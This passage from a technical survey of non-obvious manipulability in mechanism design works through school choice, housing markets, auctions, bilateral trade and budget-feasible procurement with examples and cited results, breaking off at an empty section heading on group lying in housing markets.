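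Arribillaga and Bonifacio therefore weaken efficiency to unanimity, which requires only that everybody get her peak when the peaks add up to the total. They show that the own-peak-only rules that satisfy unanimity, the equal division guarantee and non-obvious manipulability are exactly those they call agreeable. An agreeable rule selects a group whose peaks add up to that group's share under equal division. The members get their peaks, and everybody else gets an equal share of the total. If everybody's peaks add up to the total, the rule must select everybody.

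With peaks of 1, 2, 5 and 8 hours, Jack and Leo form such a group, because they want 6 hours in total and equal division gives them the same total. An agreeable rule may give Jack 1 hour, Leo 5, and Kira and Mona 3 each. It may also select nobody and give everybody 3 hours. Either way, an honest person gets her peak or equal division, and no lie can rule out equal division, so there are no obvious manipulations.

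Some agreeable rules are also bossy. A designer can avoid bossiness by fixing a list of groups in advance, each contained in the one before, and always selecting the largest group whose peaks fit.

Agreeable rules can miss mutually beneficial transfers. Kira wants 2 hours and Mona wants 8, but both get 3. With single-peaked preferences, both would gain if Mona took over one of Kira's hours. An agreeable rule can't select any group that includes Kira here, so it must give her 3 hours. Every simple rule gives her 2, so no rule can be both simple and agreeable.

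## Which matching and exchange mechanisms pass the test?

A rule for dividing hours can protect everyone with equal division, but school places and houses can't be divided. People may instead have high priority at a particular school, or a house they already own. Whether a mechanism has obvious manipulations depends largely on how well it protects such claims when people report their preferences honestly.

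### Deferred acceptance and the swap it misses

Under student-proposing deferred acceptance, each pupil first applies to her favourite school. Each school holds the highest-priority applicants it has seats for and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to the next school on their lists, and a school may drop a pupil it was holding if somebody with higher priority applies. The process ends when no school rejects anybody. The Boston mechanism works the same way, except that each admission is final as soon as it is made.

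Because no admission is final until the end, a pupil can try for her favourite school without giving up her claim to the next one. The mechanism is strategy-proof for pupils and stable, which here means that no pupil prefers another school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority than her.

Suppose again that schools A, B and C have one seat each. Their priority orders, from highest to lowest, are

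- A: Eli, Fay, Dana
- B: Dana, Eli, Fay
- C: Dana, Fay, Eli.

Dana's list is A, B, C, as before. Eli's is B, A, C and Fay's is A, C, B.

| Round | Applications | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana and Fay to A, Eli to B | A rejects Dana |
| 2 | Dana to B | B rejects Eli |
| 3 | Eli to A | A rejects Fay |
| 4 | Fay to C | none |

Dana ends up at B and Eli at A, although each would rather have the other's school. They could swap without affecting Fay, so the outcome is inefficient. Efficiency in school choice counts only the pupils' preferences. Fay's application to A gets Dana rejected, Dana then takes B from Eli, and Eli takes A from Fay. Fay gains nothing from her priority over Dana at A, but it keeps the other two out of their favourite schools.

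The swap would make the outcome unstable, because Fay prefers A to C and has higher priority at A than Dana. No stable outcome is better for any pupil than the one deferred acceptance finds, so a designer who wants efficiency has to give up stability in cases like this. Knipe and Ortega report in *Maximum Implementable Improvements over Deferred Acceptance* (2025) that studies of real school systems consistently find efficiency losses under deferred acceptance.

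### Mechanisms that make the swap

The economist Onur Kesten proposed efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance in 2010. It first runs deferred acceptance and finds the last case in which a school held a pupil, rejected another while holding her, and later rejected her too. If that pupil has agreed to waive her priority, the mechanism deletes the school from her list and starts again. It repeats this until no such case remains. In the example, Fay is such a pupil, and if she has agreed, the mechanism deletes A from her list. Dana then gets A, Eli gets B and Fay still gets C, so agreeing does not hurt her. If everybody agrees to the waivers, the outcome is efficient.

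Another method treats the seats from deferred acceptance as the pupils' property and lets them trade. Dana and Eli would simply swap.

Neither method is strategy-proof. Pápai (2026), in *Singleton-Attainability and Transparent Access in Matching*, cites a theorem that no strategy-proof mechanism can improve on deferred acceptance. Suppose Dana puts C above B by reporting A, C, B.

| Eli's list | Fay's list | Dana's school if she is honest | Her school if she reports A, C, B |
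|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | C, B, A | B | A |
| B, A, C | A, C, B | A | C |

In the first row, Eli wants C. If Dana is honest, deferred acceptance gives her B, which neither of the others would trade for. If she lies, it gives her C, which the efficiency adjustment then in effect trades for Eli's seat at A. In the second row, because Dana lies, she never applies to B or sets off the chain of rejections that would have led to A.

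The lie isn't an obvious manipulation. Dana has the highest priority at B, so if she is honest she can never do worse than B. If she lies, she may end up at C.

### Why honesty already gives the best worst case

Troyan and Morrill call a mechanism stable-dominating if it is stable or improves on a stable one without assigning any pupil to a school she finds unacceptable. They proved that no such mechanism has an obvious manipulation for pupils.

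Their proof determines the worst outcome an honest pupil can get. The argument below adapts a simpler approach from Arribillaga and Pepa Risma (2023), *Obvious Manipulations in Matching without and with Contracts*. It starts with a stable mechanism and reports by the others that leave an honest Dana at the worst school she could get, say B.

1. Every school she prefers to B must be full of pupils with higher priority there, since otherwise the outcome wouldn't be stable.
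2. Now suppose each of the other pupils lists only the school they got.
3. Whatever Dana reports, the pupils at the schools she prefers keep their seats. They list nothing else, they have priority over her, and there is room for all of them. Any lie can therefore leave her at B or somewhere worse.

A mechanism that improves on this stable one still gives Dana at least B if she is honest. In step 3, it can't give her a seat at a school she prefers either, because the pupil who lost that seat would be worse off.

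A lie can't improve the best case, because an honest Dana gets her favourite school if nobody else applies to it.

The Boston mechanism fails the test because Dana can lose B by ranking truthfully, even though she has priority there. She has to rank B first to guarantee her place, while a stable mechanism would guarantee her at least B without misreporting.

The theorem leaves a designer free to choose among improvements on deferred acceptance, which can differ greatly in how many pupils they help. Knipe and Ortega construct examples with n pupils where n − 1 could gain over deferred acceptance, but both methods described above help only two. Their alternative mechanism always helps as many pupils as the agreed waivers allow. It is manipulable, but since it improves on deferred acceptance, Troyan and Morrill's theorem implies that it has no obvious manipulations.

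### Easy lies and obvious lies

Pápai compares obvious manipulability with singleton-attainability, a property that a mechanism has if a pupil who can get a school with some list can also get it by listing that school alone. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance lacks this property. In the first example, Dana gets A only because she also lists B. If she listed A alone, A would reject her in favour of Fay and Eli would keep B, leaving her without a school. Pápai proves that every other improvement on deferred acceptance lacks the property too. This could matter in Flanders, which has recently made a restricted version of the efficiency-adjusted mechanism available for secondary-school admissions.

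| Mechanism | Not obviously manipulable | Listing one school is enough to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism | no | yes |
| School-proposing deferred acceptance | yes | yes |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | yes | no |
| Deferred acceptance followed by trading | yes | no |
| Rank-Equity, with some tie-breaks | no | no |

In school-proposing deferred acceptance, schools make offers and pupils hold the best one they have received. Suppose Eli's list is B, A, C and Fay's is C, A, B. If Dana is honest, she accepts an offer from B, and Eli accepts one from A. If she lists only A, her favourite, B makes its next offer to Eli, who gives up A, and A eventually makes an offer to Dana. But if Fay's list were A, C, B, the same lie would leave Dana with no school, because Fay would take the seat at A. The lie worsens Dana's worst case, so it isn't an obvious manipulation.

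Rank-Equity runs deferred acceptance with priorities that favour pupils who rank a school lower. In one of Pápai's examples, a pupil who ranks schools truthfully may get her third choice, but she can guarantee herself one of her top two by swapping their order, because this raises her priority at her favourite.

### When the terms are negotiable

The theorem about stable mechanisms assumes that two parties, such as a doctor and a hospital, can be matched in only one way. In matching with contracts, the same doctor and hospital may agree on different salaries, hours or duties. Arribillaga and Pepa Risma show that most of the theorem fails in this setting.

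Suppose two doctors, Pia and Quinn, apply for one post at a hospital. The hospital's first choice is to hire Pia for night shifts, then Pia for day shifts, then Quinn, then Pia part-time. Everybody knows the hospital's preferences, and only the doctors can lie about theirs.

Pia prefers days to nights and won't work part-time. If hospitals make the offers, the hospital first offers her nights, and she accepts if she has reported honestly. If she instead claims that she would never work nights, the hospital offers her days next. She gets days whatever Quinn reports, because the hospital prefers Pia on days to Quinn. Her false claim is therefore an obvious manipulation.

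With contracts, a doctor who refuses an offer can get a better one from the same hospital without anyone else moving. Without contracts, she can gain only if her refusal starts a chain of moves that frees a place elsewhere, and other doctors may prevent that.

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance also fails. Now suppose Pia will only work part-time. If she is honest and Quinn wants the post, Quinn gets it. But suppose she claims she would also accept day shifts.

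1. The hospital first rejects her part-time application and holds Quinn's.
2. She then applies for days, and the hospital rejects Quinn.
3. Quinn's application has blocked Pia's without getting Quinn the post, so the mechanism deletes it and starts again.
4. Pia applies part-time, has no competition and gets the post.

If Quinn doesn't want the post, Pia gets it part-time whether she lies or not. The lie never hurts her and improves her worst case from no job to the job she wants. Arribillaga and Pepa Risma use the term "very obvious manipulation" for a lie that never hurts the person telling it. Any efficient mechanism that is stable or improves on a stable one would have to produce these same outcomes, so the problem isn't specific to the efficiency adjustment.

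Doctor-proposing deferred acceptance still passes the test if hospitals don't treat doctors as complements, meaning that losing one candidate never makes a hospital reject another it would have hired. This condition alone doesn't make the mechanism strategy-proof, but it becomes so if hospitals also never hire fewer doctors when they get more applications. Arribillaga and Pepa Risma leave open whether any other stable-dominating mechanism passes when there are contracts.

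### Minimising the average rank

A designer who cares less about priorities may want as many people as possible to get something near the top of their lists. The rank-minimising mechanism chooses an assignment with the lowest average rank, where a first choice counts as 1, a second choice as 2 and so on. The assignment is efficient because any change that helped somebody and hurt nobody would lower the average.

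Troyan cites research by Ortega and Klein in which this mechanism was more efficient and fairer than deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, in simulations and with data from Hungarian secondary schools. But the Hungarian pupils submitted their lists under deferred acceptance and might have reported differently under a mechanism that isn't strategy-proof.

Several assignments often share the lowest average, and whether the mechanism passes the test can depend on how it breaks ties. Suppose it breaks them by giving Dana the nearest school possible, and that B is nearest to her, then C, then A. Dana reports her true ranking, which is still A, B, C. Eli reports the same ranking, and Fay reports B, A, C. Two assignments have the lowest total, 5. Both send Fay to B, and they differ only in whether Dana or Eli gets A and the other gets C. The tie-break sends Dana to C because it is nearer to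 her than A.

Dana can rule this out by reporting B, A, C. If an assignment sends her to C, swapping her with the pupil at B lowers her reported rank from 3 to 1 and raises the other pupil's by at most 2. The total therefore falls or stays the same, and if it stays the same, the tie-break chooses the assignment that sends Dana to B. She never ends up at C, so the lie is an obvious manipulation.

Troyan proves that a rank-minimizing mechanism is not obviously manipulable if it chooses by lottery and gives every assignment with the lowest average rank some chance. A lottery with equal probabilities meets this condition. Without the condition, whether the mechanism is obviously manipulable depends on how it breaks ties.

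The lottery helps because it leaves Dana no lie that rules out C. If everybody submits the same list as Dana, every assignment that fills the schools in the order of that list has the lowest average, so she may get any of the schools needed to seat everybody. With three pupils and three seats, that includes C, and the same can happen with any list she submits. In general, an honest pupil's worst case is the last school needed if everybody shares her ranking. Under any false ranking, the schools needed include one she likes no better than that school. An honest pupil's best case is her favourite school, which she gets if the pupils' first choices exactly match the available seats.

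This doesn't show that people would report their preferences honestly. *Strategic manipulation of preferences in the rank minimization mechanism* (2024) finds that the mechanism's assignments can have much better rank distributions than those of methods based on random priority, but are sensitive to strategic misreporting.

The right to refuse an assignment also matters. Okumura (2024), in *Strategic Analysis of Fair Rank-Minimizing Mechanisms with Agent Refusal Option*, shows that honesty is not a dominated strategy under fair rank-minimizing mechanisms if nobody can refuse. Suppose instead that students can refuse, and that Dana's first choice is A and her second is a private school with room for everyone. If she lists them honestly, sending her to the private school raises the average rank only a little. If she lists the private school last, sending her there raises the average much more.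 With an even lottery, this lie can't reduce her chance of getting A and may increase it. If she gets B or C, she can refuse and go to the private school anyway. The lie is therefore safe, but it isn't an obvious manipulation, because her best and worst cases are the same as with an honest list.

### Trading houses

Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf introduced the housing market model in 1974. Each person owns one house and may want to trade it for another, but nobody uses money. The model also describes kidney exchange, where each patient has a willing but incompatible donor. The patient is the owner and the donor's kidney is the house.

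The standard mechanism is top trading cycles. Each person points to the owner of their favorite house, and may point to themselves. There is always at least one cycle, in which each person points to the next and the last points to the first. People in a cycle get the houses whose owners they point to, and leave. The others then point again, choosing among the remaining houses.

*Non-obvious Manipulability with Groups in Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets* (Demoor, Jané-Ballarín and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three people, whom we can call Rosa, Sam and Tara.

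| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Tara's house | Sam's house | her own |
| Sam | Tara's house | Rosa's house | his own |
| Tara | Sam's house | Rosa's house | her own |

In the first round, Rosa and Sam point to Tara, and Tara points to Sam. Sam and Tara form a cycle, so they swap houses and leave. Rosa can then only point to herself, so she keeps her own house.

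This mechanism is efficient and strategy-proof. It is also individually rational, since nobody has to accept a house they like less than their own. Ma (1994) proved that no other mechanism has all three properties.

Other mechanisms become available if we give up strategy-proofness. For example, Rosa and Sam might be neighbours who always trade with each other before anybody trades with Tara. They would first swap houses because each prefers the other's. Rosa would then own Sam's old house, which Tara wants, and could exchange it for Tara's. Rosa and Tara would get their first choices and Sam his second. The average rank is better than under top trading cycles, where Sam and Tara got their first choices and Rosa got her last.

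This mechanism is also efficient and individually rational, so by Ma's theorem it can't be strategy-proof. Sam can gain by claiming to prefer his own house to Rosa's. The neighbours then don't trade at first, and he swaps houses with Tara. But if Tara wants to keep her house, the lie leaves him in his own when he could have had Rosa's.

### Every reasonable mechanism passes

Sam's lie isn't an obvious manipulation. Demoor and colleagues prove that no efficient and individually rational mechanism for housing markets has an obvious manipulation. Their proof needs only two sets of reports by the other people.

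Suppose everybody except Sam likes their own house best. Individual rationality means that they all keep their houses, so Sam keeps his too, whatever he reports. If he is honest, he never gets anything worse than his own house, so no lie improves his worst case.

In the best case, an honest report gets Sam his favourite house, and no lie can improve on that. If he likes his own house best, an honest report guarantees that he keeps it. Otherwise, say he likes Tara's best. Suppose Tara likes Sam's house best and her own second, and everybody else likes their own best. The others keep their houses, so Sam and Tara either swap or stay where they are. Staying would be inefficient because both would gain from swapping, so they swap.

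The argument uses efficiency only to ensure that two people make a swap that benefits both, so a weaker condition, pair efficiency, is enough, as Doi and colleagues show. A mechanism is pair efficient if no two people would both gain by exchanging the houses it assigns them. Such a mechanism can still miss a trade among three people. Suppose Rosa wants Sam's house, Sam wants Tara's and Tara wants Rosa's, and each likes their own second best. If all three keep their own houses, no two of them can make a swap that helps both, but a three-way trade would give everyone their favourite.

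Doi and his co-authors also extend the result to restricted preferences. Suppose the houses stand in order along a road and everyone has single-peaked preferences over their locations. Tara may then be unable to rank Sam's house first and her own second, because other houses may lie between them. But it is enough that she prefers his house to hers, because if everybody else likes their own house best and keeps it, only their two houses are left for Sam and Tara.

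The proof therefore works if, for each house, some allowed preference ranks it first. It also works, with different reports, if for each house some allowed preference ranks it last. That covers single-dipped preferences, under which people want to be as far as possible from their least favourite location, for instance because it is noisy. To leave Sam with his own house, we can suppose that everybody else ranks it last, so nobody would give up their own for it. To give him Tara's, we can suppose that everybody else, including Tara, ranks hers last. Then only Sam or Tara can end up with it, and if Tara still had it, she and Sam would both want to swap.

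Such restrictions on preferences matter much more for obvious strategy-proofness. Top trading cycles has no obviously strategy-proof version in general, but Doi and co-authors cite a proof by Tamura that it has one when preferences are single-dipped.

### Why ownership makes the test so easy to pass

A lie is an obvious manipulation in the worst case only if its worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of honesty. This is impossible in a housing market. If Sam is honest, at worst he keeps his own house. No lie can guarantee him anything better, because the other owners can always refuse to trade.

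In school choice, efficiency and individual rationality aren't enough to pass the test. The Boston mechanism has both properties, but individual rationality protects Dana only from schools she finds unacceptable, so it doesn't protect her from C. She can guarantee herself B by lying, because the other pupils have no right to keep her out of it.

The rank-minimising mechanism shows the same difference. When pupils own nothing, it may need a lottery to avoid obvious manipulations. In a housing market, a mechanism could choose the assignment with the lowest average rank among those that leave nobody worse off than in their own house. It would always be efficient and individually rational, so it would pass the test with any tie-break.

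## What does the test allow when money changes hands?

In a housing market, the worst-case part of the test is easy to meet, because an owner can always keep her house. The same is largely true of auctions and other markets that people can leave without loss, where the best-case part is harder to meet.

With money, an outcome consists of what a person gets and what she pays. Economists usually assume that her utility is the value to her of what she gets minus what she pays, so a licence worth $10 to her gives her a utility of $3 if she pays $7. Individual rationality then means that an honest bidder never pays more than her bid. Most results on auctions also exclude subsidies, so the auctioneer never pays anybody to take part.

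### Two ways to price the same licences

Troyan and Morrill compared two common ways of selling several identical objects, in both of which the highest bids win. In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays what she bid, while in a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the highest losing bid for each object. *Non-obvious manipulability and efficiency in package assignment problems with money* (Shinozaki, 2023) summarises their finding that the pay-as-bid auction is obviously manipulable and the uniform-price auction isn't.

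An honest bid never earns a profit when winners pay what they bid. If Uma values a licence at $10, bidding $6 instead of $10 raises her best-case profit from zero to $4.

The uniform-price auction isn't strategy-proof when bidders want more than one object. Suppose two licences are for sale. Uma values one licence at $10 and a second at $6, and a rival bids $5 for a single licence.

| Uma's two bids | Licences she wins | Price of each | Her profit |
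|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $6 | 2 | $5 | $6 |
| $10 and $0 | 1 | $0 | $10 |

With the second pair of bids, Uma gives up one licence to get the other free. This isn't an obvious manipulation. If nobody else bids, Uma gets both licences for nothing by bidding honestly, and no lie can beat that profit of $16. A lie also can't guarantee her a profit, because others may outbid her.

In *Willy Wonka Mechanisms*, Archbold and colleagues prove that an efficient auction in which each bidder either wins or loses satisfies the best-case condition if and only if every bidder can win for free, whatever her value. Suppose Uma values the licence at $10 and would always pay at least $2 if she bid honestly and won. If she bid $1 instead and everybody else bid zero, efficiency would give her the licence and individual rationality would limit the price to $1. Lying would therefore raise her best case from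 at most $8 to at least $9.

### Which allocations can payments support?

A designer who uses money chooses both who gets what and who pays what. In *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade*, Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2022) ask which allocation rules can be combined with payments so that no obvious manipulations remain. Their agents are single-parameter, meaning one number, the value of a unit, describes each agent's preferences.

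Strategy-proofness requires that a bidder never get less when she raises her bid and the others' bids stay the same. NOM's requirement is much weaker. Each possible bid has a set of amounts that the bidder may get, depending on the others' bids. The allocation rule is overlapping if we can pick one amount from each set so that the picks never fall as the bid rises. Archbold and his co-authors prove that payments that make the mechanism NOM exist if and only if the rule is overlapping.

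The payments for the picked cases can follow the formula that strategy-proofness prescribes for every case. If a(t) is the amount picked for a bid of t, the bidder pays

t·a(t) − ∫₀ᵗ a(u) du.

If we can pick one whole object for every bid, this is t − t = 0, so the bidder again wins for free. The remaining payments only have to keep the bidder's utility between her best and worst cases.

Even an absurd allocation rule can be overlapping. Suppose an auctioneer gives a licence to the second-highest bidder. A bidder in second place loses the licence if she raises her bid to first place, so no payments can make the rule strategy-proof. But if people can bid any positive amount, every bid could win or lose, so we can pick "one licence" for every bid. The rule then has no obvious manipulations if the licence is free. No payments can remove the obvious manipulations from a rule that always serves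 people who bid less than $5 and never serves anybody else, because the picks would have to fall from one to zero as bids rise.

### One buyer and one seller

In bilateral trade, a seller can supply one item at a cost only she knows, and a buyer has a value for it only he knows. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that efficient trade is generally impossible without an outside subsidy if both sides must expect to gain from taking part and honesty must be each side's best strategy on average. Their theorem assumes that the value and the cost are independent and come from overlapping ranges, so it isn't clear in advance whether the two should trade.

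NOM doesn't involve averages, so this theorem leaves open whether NOM permits efficient trade. Archbold and colleagues report that Troyan and Morrill found it doesn't, since every mechanism for bilateral trade that is efficient, individually rational and free of subsidies is obviously manipulable.

Suppose the buyer makes a bid and the seller an ask, both in whole dollars from 0 to 100. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. A buyer who values the item at $80 and bids honestly pays at least $40. If he bids $20, he could pay as little as $10, so the lie improves his best case.

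No other way of setting the price avoids the problem:

1. The buyer can bid $0. If the seller asks $0, they trade and he pays nothing. An honest buyer must therefore also have some chance of getting the item for nothing.
2. The seller can ask $100. If the buyer bids $100, they trade and she gets $100. An honest seller must therefore also have some chance of getting $100.
3. Without a subsidy, a buyer can get the item for nothing only if the seller asks $0, and a seller can get $100 only if the buyer bids $100.
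4. Now suppose the buyer bids $100 and the seller asks $0. By the previous steps, the price would have to be both $0 and $100.

Archbold and his co-authors show that a subsidy proportional to the buyer's payment doesn't help, however large the proportion, because it is zero when the buyer pays nothing. A flat subsidy does help. If the buyer pays the seller's ask and the seller receives the buyer's bid, neither can gain by lying, but someone else has to cover the difference, which can be as much as $100.

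The worst-case condition is much easier to meet. For example, the buyer could pay his bid and the seller could receive her ask, while an intermediary keeps the difference. No lie guarantees either of them a profit, because the other side's report may prevent the trade or make it unprofitable.

| What the mechanism must satisfy, besides individual rationality | Possible? |
|---|---|
| Efficiency, no subsidy, worst-case condition | yes |
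| Efficiency, no subsidy, best-case condition | no |
| Efficiency, subsidy proportional to the buyer's payment, best-case condition | no |
| Efficiency, flat subsidy of up to $100, both conditions | yes |
| No subsidy, both conditions, but not full efficiency | yes |

For the last row, Archbold and his co-authors describe all the mechanisms that qualify. In each, the lowest possible price is the same for every buyer who might trade, and the highest possible price is the same for every seller who might trade. A fixed price of $50 is a simple example, but it misses every trade in which both reports are below $50 or both are above it.

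Their description allows mechanisms that lose far less. Suppose all prices must lie between $1 and $99. A buyer who bids $100 must then have a chance of paying $1, and a seller who asks $0 must have a chance of getting $99. These no longer have to happen at the same pair of reports:

| | Seller asks $0 | Seller asks $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer bids $99 | price $1 | price $99 |
| Buyer bids $100 | price $99 | price $1 |

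Buyers with lower bids can pay $1 whenever the ask is $0 or $1. Sellers with higher asks can get $99 whenever the bid is $99 or $100. All other trades can split the difference. This mechanism has no obvious manipulations. It skips a trade only if both sides report $0 or both report $100, when neither side would gain from trading. The impossibility therefore depends on a definition of efficiency that requires even those trades.

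Still, the new mechanism does little to discourage lying. If the buyer's value is $80 and the seller asks $20, the buyer pays $50 if he bids honestly and $25 if he bids $30, the same as if they always split the difference. The mechanism passes the test only because a few extreme asks would get an honest buyer a very low price.

### Golden tickets and wooden spoons

Archbold and colleagues turn this trick into a general method for auctions. In a Willy Wonka mechanism, every possible bid has a golden ticket, which is a set of bids by the others that lets the bidder win for free, and a wooden spoon, which is a set that makes her lose. The golden ticket means that no lie can beat her best outcome from bidding honestly, and the wooden spoon means that no lie can guarantee her a profit. Among auctions where bidders either win or lose, and that always secure some fixed fraction of the highest possible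 total value and revenue, the Willy Wonka mechanisms are exactly the ones that are not obviously manipulable.

The advantage over strategy-proof auctions is revenue, because the auctioneer can charge people their full bids in nearly all other cases. In one design, the set of bidders with the highest total value wins and each pays their bid, except that the lowest winning bidder pays nothing when the number of winners reaches its maximum, τ. Revenue is always at least 1 − 1/τ of the sum of the winning bids.

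For example, with five licences and bids of $10, $9, $8, $7, $6 and $2, the auctioneer collects $34 of a possible $40. A uniform-price auction would collect only $10, or nothing without the sixth bidder. The contrast is sharpest for digital goods, which a seller can copy without limit. Archbold and his co-authors cite a 2006 result by Goldberg and others that no truthful auction for such goods can guarantee any fixed fraction of even the revenue from the best single price.

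The guarantee is worthless when only one bidder can win, because a golden ticket then gives away all the revenue. It also measures revenue against the bids, not against how much the bidders value the licences. In the example, the bidder who values a licence at $10 could bid $5, become the lowest winner and pay nothing.

Shinozaki uses a similar idea for bidders with limited budgets. Somebody may value a licence at $10 but have only $6 to spend. If budgets are private, no strategy-proof rule is efficient, individually rational and free of subsidies, even for a single object. Shinozaki starts with a rule that caps each person's values at her budget, maximises the total of these capped values and charges each winner her capped value for what she gets. This rule has the other three properties but is obviously manipulable. Shinozaki then changes it slightly, giving all the objects for free to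 a bidder whose values are far enough above everybody else's, and the new rule passes the test.

### Making everybody equally well off

Golden tickets can also reconcile efficiency with egalitarian-equivalence, a strict form of equality that Pazner and Schmeidler proposed in 1978. It requires a single reference outcome that every person likes exactly as much as her own. Suppose a city has two identical market stalls, and four traders value a stall at $10, $8, $5 and $3. The reference outcome might be "a stall for $5" or "no stall and no payment".

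If the two highest bidders win and pay the highest losing bid, $5, no reference outcome works. The first three traders are indifferent between what they get and a stall for $5, but the fourth would rather have nothing. If the fourth trader also valued a stall at $5, a stall for $5 would work as the reference outcome for everybody. When the losing values differ, an efficient mechanism without subsidies has to leave everybody exactly as well off as if they got nothing and paid nothing. The winners must therefore pay their full values of $10 and $8, as in a pay-as-bid auction.

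*Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (Kurashita and Sakai, 2025) shows that a mechanism that is strategy-proof, egalitarian-equivalent, individually rational and free of subsidies can hand out stalls only when all the losing values are equal. No such mechanism is efficient if at least two people have to go without a stall.

Replacing strategy-proofness with NOM makes efficiency possible. The mechanism can charge winners their own bids when the losing bids differ, and the common losing bid when they are all equal. If all the losers report zero, the winners pay nothing, so every trader who wants a stall has a golden ticket.

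Kurashita and Sakai call this possibility highly limited, because it relies on reports in which everybody outside the top group values a stall at zero. In most cases, nobody gains from taking part, and two people may pay different prices for identical stalls. The trader who pays $10 would envy the one who pays $8, so the mechanism isn't envy-free.

### Hiring on a budget

In procurement, the designer pays the agents. *The Effectiveness of Golden Tickets and Wooden Spoons for Budget-Feasible Mechanisms* (de Keijzer, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) studies an organisation that wants to hire the most valuable team it can within a budget. It knows each provider's value to it, but only the providers know their own costs.

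The researchers compare the team a mechanism hires with the best team the organisation could afford if it only had to cover the providers' costs. The table gives the approximation factors for individually rational mechanisms, ignoring limits on computing time. A factor of 2 means the hired team is always worth at least half as much as the best team.

| | Strategy-proof | Not obviously manipulable |
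|---|---|---|
| Without randomness | no better than 1 + √2, or about 2.41 | 2, the best possible |
| With randomness | no better than 2 | 1 + ε, for any ε above zero |

The guarantees for NOM hold whenever adding a provider never lowers a team's value and a combined team is worth no more than the sum of its parts' values.

The deterministic mechanism first checks whether one provider is worth at least as much as all the others together. If so, it hires her and pays her the whole budget, which guarantees at least half the best possible value. Otherwise it uses golden tickets and wooden spoons. For a budget of $100 and three providers, numbered from most to least valuable, these are:

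| Provider | Golden ticket | Wooden spoon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 both claim costs of $100 | 2 and 3 both claim $0 |
| 2 | 1 claims $0 and 3 claims $100 | 1 and 3 both claim $0 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 both claim $0 | 1 and 2 both claim $100 |

A provider with a golden ticket gets the job and the whole $100 if she claims less than $100. A provider with a wooden spoon gets no pay. Otherwise, the mechanism hires the best affordable team and pays each member what they claim. In the special cases it sometimes hires a worse team, but always one worth at least half as much as the best. A randomised version can draw the special cases from a large set, so any given claims are very unlikely to trigger one.

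As in bilateral trade, the best-case condition is more restrictive than the worst-case condition. By itself, it rules out any factor below 2 for deterministic mechanisms, whereas the worst-case condition alone allows a factor equal to the golden ratio, about 1.62.

de Keijzer and colleagues neither endorse nor reject NOM as the right standard for people who reason imperfectly, and ask only how much better mechanisms can do under it. Their guarantees use the costs that providers claim. Suppose the three providers' true costs are $20, $30 and $40, so the best team includes all of them and leaves $10 unspent. The first could claim $30 instead of $20, keep the job and make a profit of $10. Padding her claim in this way never hurts her, because her golden ticket depends only on the others' claims and an honest claim earns her nothing without it.

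## Is the test too weak, and what happens when groups are considered?

In some settings, few reasonable mechanisms fail non-obvious manipulability (NOM), so the test does little to help a designer choose among them. In a housing market, every efficient and individually rational mechanism passes, so Doi et al. and Demoor et al. both call the test too weak there. In voting, most familiar rules pass once there are a few voters, and so do some absurd ones, such as the rule that elects y if an odd number of people vote for it.

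In other settings, some mechanisms pass the test and others fail. In cake-cutting, leftmost leaves passes and cut-and-choose fails, and in school choice, deferred acceptance passes and the Boston mechanism fails. Troyan takes failure as a sign that people are likely to manipulate the mechanism in practice.

The results differ because one person's report can rule out more outcomes in some settings than in others. Dana can rule out school C by ranking B first, but no owner can rule out ending up in her own house, and one voter among many can rarely rule out a candidate. Arribillaga and colleagues point out that many voting rules pass the test because a single voter has so little influence. A group has more influence, and its members may know one another's preferences. In 2026, three teams of researchers extended the test to groups in two different ways.

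### Knowing what your own group reports

In the version by Demoor and colleagues, each person belongs to a fixed group and knows what its other members report, but people still lie individually. To judge a lie, a person holds those reports fixed and considers everything that outsiders might report. A mechanism satisfies NOM with groups if no lie improves a person's best or worst case, whatever the rest of their group reports.

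This condition is ordinary NOM when everybody is in a group of their own, and strategy-proofness when everybody is in one group, because there are then no outsiders and each report leads to a single outcome. Merging groups can only make the condition stricter, because a lie that improves the worst or best case over all reports still does so for some fixed reports by the new group members.

Demoor and colleagues also require group rationality, which means that everyone does at least as well as she would if her group ran top trading cycles by itself. They take this idea from kidney exchange, where hospitals have withheld patients who are easy to match and shared only the hard cases. A hospital has less reason to withhold patients if they can't lose by joining the larger pool.

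Top trading cycles on the whole market can violate group rationality. In the earlier example, Sam and Tara swap houses and Rosa keeps her own. But Rosa and Sam each prefer the other's house to their own, so if they form a group, Rosa could have had Sam's house by trading within it. By Ma's theorem, a designer who wants efficiency and group rationality with these groups must therefore give up strategy-proofness.

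The researchers propose a family of mechanisms that trade in stages:

1. Each group runs top trading cycles by itself.
2. Larger sets, each made up of whole groups, run it again with the houses that people now hold. The designer fixes these sets and their order in advance.
3. Everybody runs it together.

For kidney exchange, the stages might be hospitals, then countries, then the whole world. The mechanism in which Rosa and Sam trade before Tara joins them is a small example. Sam can profit by falsely claiming to prefer his own house to Rosa's, but this isn't an obvious manipulation even if he knows Rosa's report. If he is honest, he gets Rosa's house at worst and Tara's at best. If he lies, he still gets Tara's house at best, but his own at worst.

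All these staged mechanisms are efficient, group rational and NOM with groups. Demoor and colleagues also prove that every mechanism with these three properties has the same envelope, meaning the best and worst houses each person can get, given her group's reports. The worst is the house she would get if her group traded by itself, as it does when all outsiders want to keep their own houses.

Her best case is her favourite among the houses that can still change hands. Some houses can't, because the people who get them within the group prefer them to anything still available. For example, if Rosa liked Sam's house best, she would get it in the first stage and never give it up. But she actually prefers Tara's house, so both she and Sam may still hope for it.

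The envelope doesn't determine what happens between the extremes. Versions with and without a national stage have the same envelope, so the theorem gives a designer no reason to include the stage or leave it out. This envelope doesn't guarantee NOM with groups either. A mechanism might also sometimes give Sam a house that he ranks between his best and worst cases. Someone in his place with different tastes might like that house best and be able to get it only by imitating Sam.

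### Lying together in a housing market

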